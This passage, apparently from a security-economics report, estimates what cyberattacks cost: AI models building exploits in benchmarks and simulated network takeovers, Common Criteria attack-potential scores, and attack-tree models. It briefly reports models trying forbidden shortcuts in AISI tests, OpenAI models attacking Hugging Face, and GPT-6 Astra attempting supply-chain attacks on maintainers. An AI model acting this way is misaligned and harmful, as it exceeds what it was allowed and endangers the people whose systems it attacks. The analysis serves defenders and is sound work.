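The second case was FFmpeg, a library that much of the world's software uses to process video. Several hundred runs cost roughly $10,000 and found several important flaws. One had been in the code for 16 years, even though researchers had fed FFmpeg millions of random video files to look for crashes. But Carlini and colleagues thought this flaw would be hard to turn into a working exploit.

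Both searches had an unusually reliable way to count successes, because a standard tool detects when a program misuses memory. Other results are harder to count. In AISI's cyber tests, models sometimes try forbidden shortcuts, so AISI staff read the transcripts before publishing success rates.

### Turning a patch into an exploit

An N-day costs less to find than a zero-day because the maker's patch shows where the flaw was. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known Linux flaws, and the model chose 40 that looked exploitable. For more than half of those, it wrote an exploit that gives an ordinary user administrator access to the machine. Carlini and colleagues documented two of these exploits. One cost under $1,000 and the other under $2,000, and each took a day or less. They picked these two to show the model's abilities, so the prices aren't averages.

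The Windows test that Xiao and colleagues published in June 2026 is better evidence because it started from a fixed set of targets. These were 21 flaws in the core of Windows that Microsoft had patched in January and February, after every tested model's training data ended. The agent had the unpatched and patched versions of the program, Microsoft's short public advisory and a live Windows machine to experiment on. It started with an ordinary user's rights and made three attempts at each flaw.

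Mythos Preview crashed the machine using 18 of the 21 flaws, at a total cost of about $2,200. From the same set of flaws, it then built eight exploits that gave it full control, for $15,700. On average, a full-control exploit therefore cost about 16 times as much as a crash.

| Test | What counted as success | Successes | Spending | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular, misused encryption | Solving the challenge | 1.7% of runs | $3.81 a run | $224 |
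| Irregular, network movement | Solving the challenge | 4.16% of runs | $40.18 a run | $965 |
| OpenBSD, zero-day | Finding a critical flaw (a crash) | 1 | Under $20,000 | Under $20,000 |
| Windows, N-day | Crashing the machine | 18 of 21 flaws | $2,200 | $120 |
| Windows, N-day | Full control | 8 of 21 flaws | $15,700 | $2,000 |

Eight successes give a much more precise estimate than one success does. If the 21 flaws are a fair sample and each costs about $750 to attempt, the 95% interval for the cost per exploit is about $1,200 to $4,100.

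For comparison, human researchers in RAND's 2017 study typically needed 22 days, which would cost about $44,000. The software was different, so the twentyfold saving is only a rough estimate.

The experiment also showed that human judgements of attack effort can go out of date. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to lead to a working exploit. Mythos Preview triggered crashes using 13 of those 14 and took full control through one that Microsoft had rated unlikely. Xiao and colleagues think the ratings reflect what human researchers can do.

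Speed also matters for N-days, because they lose their value as people install the patch. The model produced all 18 crashes within six hours. Microsoft's automatic update service for businesses typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of a company's computers, and forces a restart only on day 11.

The result for Firefox was similar. Starting from 18 patches, Mythos Preview built eight working exploits in about 12 hours. But the exploits targeted the JavaScript engine on its own. The full browser runs that engine inside a sandbox, which limits what an attacker can reach from it, so an attack on a real user would need at least one more flaw.

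### Simulated attacks on whole networks

A break-in at a company usually involves many steps after the first exploit. To test AI models on this kind of attack, AISI built "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, from looking around to taking over the network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. AISI caps each AI run at 100 million tokens.

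AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the simulation, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, reports that a later version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The later version of Mythos Preview also completed a second simulation, of an industrial plant, in 3 of 10 attempts. The earlier version had never completed it.

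AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that a full run of 100 million tokens costs about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6. It costs an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which are both open-weight models, meaning anyone can download their weights.

AISI doesn't give a cost for the Mythos runs. If each run cost $425, five times as much as an Opus run, a takeover of the simulated network would cost about $1,400 at the earlier success rate and $700 at the later one. A human expert at $100 an hour would cost $2,000. But with only ten attempts, three successes are compatible with a true success rate from 7% to 65%, which puts the earlier cost between $650 and $6,400. The difference between three successes and six could also be due to chance.

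AISI reports that DeepSeek V4-Pro completed none of its ten attempts, which cost $1.19 each, or $12 in total. By the rule for unsolved tasks, a success probably costs more than $4, but that bound is too low to be useful to a defender. An attacker could buy 840 more attempts for $1,000. But V4-Pro got less far on average than Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older and weaker model, and if it gets stuck at the same few steps every time, more attempts won't help. The number of steps completed is more informative here than the price.

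In July 2026 AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). TechInformed reported that it completed the corporate network test in 1 of 10 attempts. Moonshot later released the weights, so anyone can now run it.

These networks are easier to attack than real ones. The evaluators give the model a foothold inside the network and build in the vulnerabilities. No staff are watching and no security software is running, so the model faces no penalty for actions that would set off alarms.

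### Harder tests and newer models

Two academic groups built tests that cover only exploit building. ExploitBench, from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the company Bugcrowd, uses 41 patched flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview gained full control of the engine through 21 of them. Only one other model gained full control, through two flaws and with the help of private software. In ExploitGym, a larger test of 898 flaws, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 within a two-hour limit, and Opus 4.6 on 15. These runs had the usual software defences switched off, so they understate what a real exploit costs.

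Other tests measure what an attack earns. Stanford CRFM's *BountyBench* (2025) uses 40 real bug bounties worth between $10 and $30,485. An agent that spent $965 per success would make a large profit on the most valuable bounty and lose money on the least valuable. Cheng and colleagues ran models against 12 smart contracts, which are programs that hold cryptocurrency. Thieves had already robbed all 12, in attacks reported after 1 January 2026. Mythos Preview stole $35 million in simulation, with up to eight tries at each contract. When that much money is at stake, the gain test depends far more on whether the agent can succeed than on the price of its tokens.

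Irregular's *FrontierCyber* describes the security lab's newer benchmark, which comes closer to real conditions. Its targets include actual phones, databases and online services with their normal defences on. They contain no planted flaws, and the agent isn't told where to look. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's successes included finding a previously unknown flaw in a widely used database that let an attacker with network access run commands on the server.

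Before any model tries a challenge, Irregular predicts how hard it will be. These predictions seem to be only approximate, since Astra solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges but only 30% of the "Medium" ones.

Astra's successful runs cost substantially less than Sol's at the same price per token. But costs don't fall with every release. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that Sol's average cost per success was similar to or slightly higher than GPT-5.5's.

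Prices per token also change, so Irregular suggests publishing token counts next to dollar amounts to let readers update old results. For example, Claude Mythos 5, which followed Mythos Preview, costs less than half as much per token, according to The Hacker News (2026). If it needed the same number of tokens, the $2,000 Windows exploits would cost under $1,000. Anthropic reports that the next version, Mythos 5.1, substantially outperforms the company's Claude Opus 5 on ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

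### What the cost figures leave out

Building the exploit is only one part of an attack. Xiao and colleagues note that their test excludes finding suitable targets, delivering the exploit to them and avoiding detection. The dollar amounts also cover only tokens, not the pay of the people who set up the experiment or of the contractors Anthropic hired to check reports by hand.

Detection changes the mathematics as well as the price. Looking for a flaw in OpenBSD happens on the attacker's own computer, where a thousand failures alert nobody, so c/p is the right measure. In a live network, a failed attempt may lead the defender to close the way in. If each failure has a probability d of ending the attack, the chance of ever succeeding, however much the attacker spends, is

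p / (p + d × (1 − p)).

If each attempt has a 1.7% chance of success, as in Irregular's first challenge, and each failure carries a 10% risk of discovery, an attacker has only about a 15% chance of succeeding before being discovered, even with an unlimited budget. Irregular likewise says that for a state attacking one sensitive target, the probability of success in a few attempts may matter more than the cost per success.

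There is little evidence on detection so far. In Irregular's short tests of individual skills, Astra scored 52% on evasion and Sol 51%, although Astra did better than Sol on every other skill. Outside the laboratory, OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. The Decoder reports that the company fended them off only with real effort. The episode shows agents can attack an organisation that is defending itself, but it doesn't give a success rate.

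Some omissions make the tests look harder than a real attack. For example, an intruder may find that someone has already done part of the work. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that, in experiments with novices, an AI model saved time and money by using the progress an earlier model had made on the same target.

Access to the models is another limit. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners, so an ordinary criminal in June 2026 couldn't have bought Windows exploits for $2,000 each. Opus 4.8, the best model on sale to the public at the time, built no Windows exploits, even with its safeguards off. Mythos 5 is also restricted to vetted users. Its public counterpart, Fable 5, passes suspicious security requests to the weaker Opus 4.8.

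No one controls access to open-weight models in this way. In July, AISI estimated that the best of them trailed the leading closed models by four to seven months on its cyber tests. The gap was wider for complete exploits. The Decoder reported that neither Kimi K3 nor GLM-5.2 built a complete exploit for any of the 41 V8 flaws, while leading US models built them for 20. In May, Cheng and colleagues expected models as good as Mythos Preview to be widely available within six to twelve months.

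Because of these gaps, the OpenBSD result is of little use for estimating the price of phone exploits. The $5 million to $7 million that Crowdfense offers for an iPhone chain is at least 250 times the $20,000 OpenBSD figure, but that ratio doesn't measure how much AI has cut the cost of an attack, because the two exploits do different things. The OpenBSD flaw only makes a computer stop working, which the owner notices straight away, and doesn't let anyone read a file. The phone chain has to defeat several layers of defence, take control without any action by the victim and stay hidden. On Windows, going from a crash to full control multiplied the cost by 16, even though the agent already had an ordinary user's access and a patch that showed it where to look.

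The phone chain also has to be reliable, since an attacker may get only one chance to use it. In one ExploitBench case, Mythos Preview wrote an exploit that worked almost every time for a flaw whose public exploits were unreliable. Running a complete phone attack through zero-days and recording the spending would give a fair comparison. FrontierCyber includes some phone challenges of this kind, but Irregular has published no cost for a complete chain.

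### Friction and hard barriers

Carlini and colleagues expect AI to considerably weaken defences that rely on friction, which makes an attack tedious, because models get through tedious steps quickly. They expect hard barriers, which make an attack impossible unless the attacker defeats the barrier itself, to remain important.

Suppose a defence relies on friction and adds 40 hours of dull, routine work to an attack. At $100 an hour, that work costs a human attacker $4,000. If an agent can do it for $50 in tokens, the cost the defence adds falls by almost 99%, even though nobody has found a flaw in it.

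The best evidence that defensive barriers work against AI models comes from Linux. Mythos Preview found many Linux flaws that an attacker could trigger over the network, but in several thousand runs it couldn't turn any of them into a working remote exploit, because Linux has several layers of defence. Assuming 3,000 runs at $20 each, the cost per run on OpenBSD, the attempts would have cost $60,000, and a success would probably cost more than $20,000 on average. Irregular likewise saw no successful attack by GPT-6 Astra on a fully hardened target, and the model solved none of the "Elite" challenges.

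Some of the evidence on the other side comes from the same work. Carlini and colleagues name KASLR as one of the hard barriers. It places the core of the operating system at a random position in memory each time the computer starts, so an attacker who can change memory doesn't know where to make the change. Mythos Preview got past it by finding a second flaw that revealed the position. In nearly a dozen cases, it combined two to four flaws to go from an ordinary account to full control of a Linux machine. It also escaped V8's sandbox in more than half of the ExploitBench cases. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that in OpenAI's assessment, Astra took control of an unnamed operating system with a hardened core within 12 hours.

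Most of this evidence is consistent once it is sorted by where the attacker starts. The attacks that got past barriers began inside, with a user account or with code already running in the browser engine, while the failed attacks on Linux came from outside. An outsider can interact with fewer parts of the system and so has fewer places to look for the second flaw. Mythos Preview did take over the FreeBSD operating system from outside, but only through code that the usual protections happened not to cover.

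So a barrier usually raises the cost of an attack by the cost of finding a flaw that defeats it, and AI is lowering that cost too. If each flaw costs $20,000 to find, a barrier that forces the attacker to find a second one raises the total from $20,000 to $40,000. If better models cut the cost per flaw to $2,000, the barrier still doubles the total but adds only $2,000.

A barrier with no flaws doesn't lose value in this way, since there's nothing for a cheaper search to find. Xiao and colleagues therefore consider removing whole classes of flaws a more durable remedy than faster patching. One way to do this is to rewrite critical code in programming languages that prevent memory errors. Even these languages let programmers switch off the protection in sections of their code. Mythos Preview found a memory flaw in such a section of a program that keeps cloud customers' virtual machines apart,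 but it couldn't build a working exploit from it.

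## Rating attack effort by points in product evaluation

Many products have no exploit market, and nobody can attack them a thousand times to count the successes. A government choosing passport chips still needs to know how hard they are to break. For such products, accredited laboratories estimate the effort of an attack with a points score called attack potential.

The laboratories work under the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security products. In *SoK*, Patel (2026) describes the process from experience as an evaluator. A laboratory tests the product against a written list of security claims, and a national authority reviews the work. More than thirty countries recognise the certificate. An evaluation takes months to years and costs hundreds of thousands of dollars.

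ISO (2026) published the fourth edition of the evaluation method, ISO/IEC 18045, in May 2026, and lists updated terminology and work steps as the main technical changes. The points below come from Common Criteria's *CEM:2022* (2022), which matches the third edition, and probably carried over to the fourth.

### Five factors and a total

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, two weeks 2, one month 4, two months 7, three 10, four 13, five 15, six 17, longer 19 |
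| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited access 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several kinds of bespoke 9 |

Restricted knowledge is information that a developer shares under a non-disclosure agreement. Only a few individuals hold critical knowledge. Easy access means the attacker needs less than a day with the product and fewer than ten samples. Difficult access means the attacker needs at least a month or at least a hundred samples. If the attacker can't get enough access, the attack counts as impossible and gets no score.

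Evaluators add up the points for each attack that works. The total falls into one of five bands. The last column gives the equivalent totals on a separate scale for smartcards.

| Total | Attack potential needed | Product resists attackers up to | Smartcard total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | No rating | 0–15 |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | Basic | 16–20 |
| 14–19 | Moderate | Enhanced-Basic | 21–24 |
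| 20–24 | High | Moderate | 25–30 |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | High | 31 or more |

The result depends on the easiest successful attack, as it does for bits of security. A product that claims to resist attackers with High attack potential fails if any working attack scores 24 or less.

Common Criteria illustrates the calculation with a pass number of four to six different digits, where the system forbids runs such as 3456. In the worst case the user picks four digits, which leaves 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 − 14 = 5,026 possibilities. The terminal allows 60 guesses an hour, so the average attack of 2,513 guesses takes about 42 hours. An attack that takes between a day and a week earns 1 point. A layman with standard equipment and no inside knowledge can do it, which adds no points, so the total is 1.

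Even this example has two small errors. It describes the attacker's access as easy, which the table scores at 1, so the total should be 2. It also calls the result too low to rate, although the table puts totals from 0 to 9 in the Basic band. Neither error changes the verdict on the pass number.

Evaluators do not count weaknesses in the cryptographic algorithms themselves, so a new attack like the one on HAWK would not lower the score of a certified product that used the broken algorithm.

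### Finding an attack and repeating it

The general method produces one total for the whole attack, but smartcard evaluators score the work of finding an attack separately from the work of repeating it on another card, roughly the distinction between fixed and marginal cost. The current rules, in *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025) from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, assume that whoever finds the attack writes a step-by-step script and that a different attacker follows it. ENISA calls this a worst case because rival criminal groups may not share their methods.

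Thiebeauld (2015) gives a typical rating for extracting an AES key from a secure chip by statistical analysis of its physical emissions. Finding the attack takes an expert (5 points) less than a month (3), with specialised equipment (3) and critical knowledge of the design (6), totalling 17. Repeating it takes a proficient person (2) less than a day (3) with specialised equipment (4), totalling 9. The sum is 26, so the chip resists Moderate attackers. If the design documents leaked, the chip would lose the 6 points for critical knowledge, and with a total of 20 it would resist only Basic attackers.

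An attack that scores 17 points for finding and 9 for repeating has the same total, 26, as one that scores 9 for finding and 17 for repeating. Someone who wants to break a thousand cards has to find the attack once but repeat it a thousand times. A bank that has issued millions of cards should therefore worry much more about the first attack, and it needs both subtotals to tell the two apart.

If every card holds the same master key and the first attack extracts it, the attack script already contains the key, so ENISA awards no points for repetition.

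### Scoring the attack on the YubiKey

In *EUCLEAK*, Roche (2024) showed how to extract the secret signing key from a YubiKey 5, a small device that people plug into a computer to prove who they are when logging in. Whoever has the key can make a working copy of the device. The YubiKey stores the key in a tamper-resistant chip made by Infineon. One step of the chip's signing calculation varied in duration, and Roche recovered the key by measuring the chip's electromagnetic emissions. To learn how Infineon's code worked, Roche first experimented on the Feitian A22, an openly sold programmable smartcard with a similar chip.

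The table is an estimate on the smartcard scale rather than a laboratory's rating, and both times are assumptions.

| Factor | Finding the attack | Points | Repeating it | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | More than a month | 5 | Less than a day | 3 |
| Expertise | Expert | 5 | Proficient, with instructions | 2 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public | 0 | Public | 0 |
| Samples needed | Fewer than 10 | 0 | Fewer than 10 | 0 |
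| Equipment | Specialised | 3 | Specialised | 4 |
| Special test samples | Similar card on open sale | 2 | Not applicable | 0 |
| Total | | 15 | | 9 |

The 2 points for test samples come from an ENISA rule about sibling products. The Feitian card was on open sale, but it wasn't publicly known that it could stand in for the YubiKey's chip, and ENISA adds some points for discovering that.

The total of 24 is well short of the 31 that a chip needs to resist High attackers. Repeating the attack may take an expert, since Kondziela (2025), in *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks*, called the original work "particularly crafty" after the security firm NCC Group took on a request to reproduce it. But even if we score an expert for the repeat, experts in several fields for the discovery and more than four months of work, the total is only 29.

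On the general scale, the verdict depends on how long the discovery took. Expertise (6), easy access (1) and specialised equipment (4) total 11 points. If the discovery and the attack took four months, the total is 24 and the chip fails at the highest level. If they took five, the total is 26 and it passes, which overstates its strength against later attackers, who would need only a day.

### When the score changes

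Roche's equipment cost €11,000, according to Candid.Technology's *Yubikey security keys found vulnerable to side-channel attacks*. ENISA classifies equipment mainly by purchase price, treating tools up to €10,000 as standard, tools up to €200,000 as specialised and anything more expensive as bespoke. It prices each tool or workstation separately, so a laboratory could argue that Roche's were all standard, although ENISA lists workstations for recording electromagnetic signals as specialised. Rating them all as standard would take 4 points off the total, and the chip would then resist only Basic attackers.

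ENISA says that experts need to revise the equipment tables from time to time as tools become cheaper and computers faster. Common Criteria (2013) lists five versions of the smartcard rules between April 2007 and May 2013, one of which updated the rating categories.

Publication also lowers an attack's score. Once the certification body decides that a technique is no longer new, evaluators stop awarding points for the time and expertise that went into developing it. For the YubiKey attack, this could remove up to 10 points, leaving 14, which is too low for any rating. Evaluators would still award points for adapting the technique to a different chip.

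AI could have a similar effect on the time and expertise scores, since agents now build some exploits within hours. *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform* (O'Donoghue, 2026) lists agentic AI only as a "new topic" for rating software attacks. O'Donoghue chairs a group of attack experts at GlobalPlatform, an industry body for secure chips.

These revisions don't affect certificates already issued, because each certificate covers one version of a product at one point in time. Some authorities therefore require new tests. For a product built from certified parts, the German and Dutch authorities require the oldest certificate to be re-evaluated every 18 months, according to *Chain of trust* (2024).

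### How certified chips failed

According to NinjaLab, Roche's company, Infineon's flaw went unnoticed for 14 years, through about 80 evaluations at the highest level. ENISA's guideline is one to three person-months of testing for a product built on an already certified chip. At that rate, 80 evaluations would take 80 to 240 person-months.

But these were probably not 80 independent searches. When a laboratory evaluates a product built on a certified chip, it normally relies on the chip's earlier certification documents instead of repeating the tests. If the first laboratory missed a flaw in the chip's cryptographic code, most of the later ones had little reason to look for it. The number of certificates that depend on a chip is therefore weak evidence of how much effort people have spent attacking it.

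Patel lists three other serious flaws, ROCA, TPM-Fail and Minerva, that researchers found in products certified at high levels. In another case, attackers beat a certified device for entering card PINs by making a hole in the casing and tapping the wiring inside with a paperclip, which earns no points for equipment. Evaluators can score only the attacks they think of, so such cases don't show that the points were wrong.

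### Repeatable tests and disputed points

Attack potential covers obstacles that a price or an operation count leaves out, such as the need for inside knowledge or for a month alone with the device. Evaluators must document their tests in enough detail for another laboratory to repeat them, and the developer can challenge a rating before the certification body makes the final decision.

Repeating a test does not guarantee the same number of points, however. The car industry's security standard includes a version of attack potential, and *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (2026) summarises complaints about it. Greiner and colleagues found that it produced inconsistent results that often did not reflect reality, and that analysts interpreted the window of opportunity very differently. On the general scale, this factor alone can move an attack by two bands, since an attack with 12 points from the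 other factors totals 13 (Enhanced-Basic) if access is easy and 22 (High) if it is difficult. These findings concern car-industry analysts, whereas accredited laboratories have a certification body to settle disagreements. A fair test would give several laboratories the same attack and compare their totals.

The laboratory's position also biases the score upward. The vendor chooses and pays the laboratory, and a product passes more easily when the attacks on it score high, so a generous count benefits both the vendor and a laboratory that wants more work.

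The points do not convert into money. When a smartcard evaluator scores the discovery of an attack, 3 points can mean up to a month of work or equipment costing €10,000 to €200,000. At $2,000 a day, a month of one expert's work costs about $40,000. Adding points would make sense if each one ruled out the same share of possible attackers, just as each extra bit of a key doubles the search. Common Criteria does not derive its points this way and describes the values as "not mathematically proven". It also notes that expertise or equipment can substitute for time, so the same attack can have several point totals.

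Totals from different tables aren't comparable either. The 24 points for the YubiKey attack would fall in the High band on the general scale. *Experimental vulnerability analysis of QKD based on attack ratings* (2020) changes both the points and the bands to suit quantum key distribution equipment, so its scores have to be read on a third scale.

The method works worst for attacks that use several flaws. O'Donoghue describes an attack on the protected area of Qualcomm phone chips that used four flaws, each scoring 6 to 8 points for discovery on the smartcard scale. Adding them would give 24 to 32, but the Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2020) forbids adding the steps of an attack, and smartcard evaluators likewise rate the whole path once. Rated this way, one expert (5) with standard equipment (1) working for more than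 a month (5) scores 11 for discovery. If a proficient person can repeat the attack in less than a day with standard equipment, that adds 7, for a total of 18.

By that score, the chip resists only Basic attackers. But O'Donoghue reports that successful remote attacks on such protected areas are rare, and that almost all of them needed several flaws. Each extra flaw adds to the score only through elapsed time, which contributes at most 6 points for discovering an attack.

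## Combining attack steps into a cost for a whole system

A points score rates one attack on one product. Many products protect a company's most valuable file, and some employees can open it without attacking anything. To estimate the cost of stealing it, an analyst lists the attack paths, each a complete sequence of steps from the attacker's starting point to the goal. The analyst then estimates the cost of each step, adds up the costs along each path and takes the lowest total.

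### Attack trees and attack graphs

The method probably comes from safety engineering, where fault trees trace an accident back to the failures that could have caused it. According to *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2013), Weiss introduced the first graphical version for security in 1991, and more than 30 approaches existed by 2013. One of the most popular is the attack tree, which Schneier explained in *Attack Trees* (1999) with the example of a safe.

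The goal, opening the safe, is at the top of the tree. The branches below it are the ways to do this: picking the lock, learning the combination, cutting the safe open and arranging a faulty installation. Each of these can split further. If the attacker needs only one of the branches, the cost is that of the cheapest, and if the attacker needs all of them, it is the sum of their costs. Eavesdropping on the combination, for example, requires both listening in and getting the owner to say it aloud, so its cost is the sum of the two. The analyst estimates the cost of the lowest branches and works upwards to the cost of the goal.

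In Schneier's example, the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to the person who knows the combination. If the owner pays that person more, so that the bribe rises by $60,000 to $80,000, the cost of opening the safe rises by only $40,000 to $60,000, because threats are now cheaper than bribery.

A tree that lists every attack path separately soon becomes too large to manage. An attack graph avoids this by drawing each level of access as a point and each attack step as an arrow between points. If every arrow has a price, software can find the cheapest attack the way a navigation program finds the shortest drive. An attack with ten stages and three possible steps at each has 3^10 = 59,049 paths, but the analyst needs to research only 30 prices.

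### An invented firm with three ways in

Suppose an engineering firm has one valuable design file. The firm and all its prices are invented. An attacker can get the file by breaking in with an exploit chain, by using a contractor's stolen password together with an N-day on an unpatched file server, or by bribing an employee.

| Path | Steps and invented prices | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit chain | Browser exploit $400,000; escape from the browser's sandbox $350,000; finding and copying the file $50,000 | $800,000 |
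| Contractor | Stolen password $2,000; getting past the second login check $8,000; N-day exploit $5,000; copying the file unnoticed $15,000 | $30,000 |
| Insider | Finding and approaching an employee with access $10,000; bribe $150,000 | $160,000 |

The cheapest path costs $30,000, so that is the estimate for the whole firm. If the firm buys better browser protection and doubles the price of the exploit chain to $1.6 million, the estimate stays at $30,000. If it updates the file server, closing the contractor path, the estimate rises to $160,000. After that, stronger passwords don't raise the estimate until the firm addresses bribery.

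The cost also depends on the attacker. Schneier points out that organised criminals may accept the risk of prison, while bored graduate students usually won't bribe or blackmail anyone. Once the firm has updated its server, an attacker who refuses to approach employees must spend $800,000 instead of $160,000.

Suppose the firm copies its files to a cloud storage account every night, and a former employee once left the access key in a public code repository. An attacker who searches for such keys might find this one for $1,000. The analyst did not know about the key, so the estimate of $30,000 was 30 times too high. Adding a path to the list can lower the minimum cost but never raise it, so even if every price is correct, the total is only an upper bound on the attacker's cost, like the work factor of the best known attack on a cipher.

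The bound is weaker for a firm than for a cipher, because cryptographers all over the world study the same cipher, while perhaps two or three people have ever tried to list the ways into the firm. Schneier recommends having someone else add attacks to the attack tree, and repeating this over several months if necessary. Mansourzadeh and Somayaji (*Towards Foundational Security Metrics*, 2024) consider it essentially impossible to capture every path through a system.

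### From single prices to chances of success

An analyst may not know what a step costs, and a step may fail even after the attacker has spent money or time on it. Krautsevich, Martinelli and Yautsiukhin account for failure in *Formal Analysis of Security Metrics and Risk* by dividing the cost of an attack into two parts. The fixed cost is what the attacker must spend to attempt the attack at all, such as the price of a special drill for a safe. The changing cost, often just the attacker's time, raises the chance of success. They argue that a minimum cost makes sense only for the fixed part, because even a little effort has some chance of working.

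Suppose an attack path has two steps, and each $10,000 attempt at a step has a 50% chance of success. Adding the price of one attempt at each step gives $20,000 for the path, but an attacker who spends that amount completes both steps only 25% of the time.

Krautsevich and colleagues define a path's chance of success as the highest chance that any division of the budget among its steps can give. With $40,000, two tries at each step give 75% × 75% = 56%, while one try at one step and three at the other give 44%. The 56% figure underestimates the chance for most real attackers, who don't have to divide the budget in advance. An attacker who moves on as soon as the first step works needs two successes in four tries, which happens 69% of the time.

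The same approach can replace the single prices in the invented firm. Let the contractor path cost between $10,000 and $100,000, the insider path between $50,000 and $500,000, and the exploit chain between $250,000 and $2.5 million. Within each range, assume that equal ratios are equally likely, so the contractor path is as likely to cost $10,000 to $20,000 as $20,000 to $40,000. The chance that a path costs at most b is then

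log10(b / L),

where L is the low end of its range. A path may also be closed whatever the attacker spends. Assume that the contractor path is open with a probability of 60%, since the firm may update the server in time, the insider path with 50% and the exploit chain with 90%.

An attacker with $30,000 has a log10(3), or 48%, chance of being able to afford the contractor path. Multiplying by the 60% chance that the path is open gives a 29% chance of success. An attacker with more money tries the cheapest path first and spends up to the top of its range before moving to the next. For an attacker with $300,000, the contractor path works 60% of the time. In the other 40% of cases, the attacker has $200,000 left for the insider path, which has a 50% × log10(4), or 30%, chance of working. The overall chance of success is 60% + 40% × 30% = 72%.

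| Attacker's budget | Firm as it is | Exploit chain twice as expensive | Contractor path closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | 29% | 29% | 0% |
| $100,000 | 60% | 60% | 15% |
| $300,000 | 72% | 72% | 39% |
| $1 million | 84% | 80% | 64% |
| $3 million | 98% | 92% | 95% |

The single estimate of $30,000 is the budget at which an attacker succeeds about three times in ten. Doubling the price of the exploit chain still makes no difference against attackers with up to $300,000. Against one with $3 million, it helps the firm more than closing the contractor path, because a rich attacker who fails on the cheap paths goes on to the expensive one. A state could pay for all three paths at once. The table also assumes that failed attempts don't alert the firm, which favours the attacker.

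Taking the lowest of several average costs also makes a system look stronger than it is. Suppose two paths each independently cost either $50,000 or $150,000 with equal probability. Each costs $100,000 on average, so the lowest average is $100,000. But an attacker who can find out which path is cheaper pays $50,000 unless both are expensive, which happens one time in four. The attacker's average cost is therefore $75,000. With ten such paths, it is barely above $50,000.

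### Attempts to measure effort

Researchers have tried since the early 1990s to replace guessed prices with measurements. Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993), in *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, started from reliability engineering, which describes a machine by its chance of running for a given time without failure. Time is a poor measure for security, because a system that nobody attacks can stay safe indefinitely. They replaced it with the attacker's effort, which covers money, time, skill and even the size of a bribe. If E is the effort needed for the next breach, their security function is

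R(e) = P(E > e),

the probability that the system survives an attack of effort e. For the invented firm, R is 40% at $100,000.

The simplest version assumes that each extra hour of effort has the same chance of producing a breach. If the mean effort to a breach is m, the probability of no breach after effort e is R(e) = exp(−e/m). Littlewood and colleagues doubted that security works this way. Attackers probably try their most promising ideas first, which should lower their chance per hour, but they also learn as they go, which should raise it. Nobody knew whether these effects cancel out. The simple version also treats a thousand attackers who each work one hour as exactly as dangerous as one attacker who works a thousand hours. R might not approach zero as effort grows, because some attacks might fail however much effort goes into them.

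The proposal's main weakness was that it included no way of combining money, time and skill into a single number e. Littlewood and colleagues acknowledged they were far from a theory that could assign a figure to a particular system, and called for experiments.

Two of them helped run a pilot experiment, which Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues (1993) described in *Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting*. They recruited final-year computer engineering students with a strong interest in computers, aiming for 10 to 15, and let them attack 22 Unix workstations that other people were using. The students had ordinary user accounts and physical access to the workstations, but not to the file server. The researchers planted no vulnerabilities. They collected the system's logs and asked the students to report what they did and why.

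In *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior*, Jonsson and Olovsson (1997) used data on student attacks to hypothesize that an attack has three phases. In the learning phase, attackers have little success, and Jonsson and Olovsson attribute any breach to luck. In the standard phase, attackers use known methods and succeed much more often. In the innovative phase, they have to invent new methods, and the chance of success is small again. The times between breaches in the standard phase followed an exponential distribution, as in the simplest version of R. A student who had worked for ten hours without success was therefore no closer to a breach than one who had just finished a break-in.

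This is a real measurement, but the target was rather easy. The attackers in the pilot were legitimate users, and the administrator checked the file server irregularly and normally didn't check the workstations at all. The exponential result also covers only the phase in which known methods work. Few known methods work on a well-maintained system, so most of the effort of breaking into it comes in the innovative phase, where there are few breaches to measure.

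Mean-time-to-compromise models extend the exponential assumption to every step of an attack graph. The analyst gives each arrow an average time instead of a price, and the model computes the average time to reach the goal. In the 1990s researchers built tools that automatically evaluated working Unix systems in a similar way, so an administrator could see how a configuration change affected the result.

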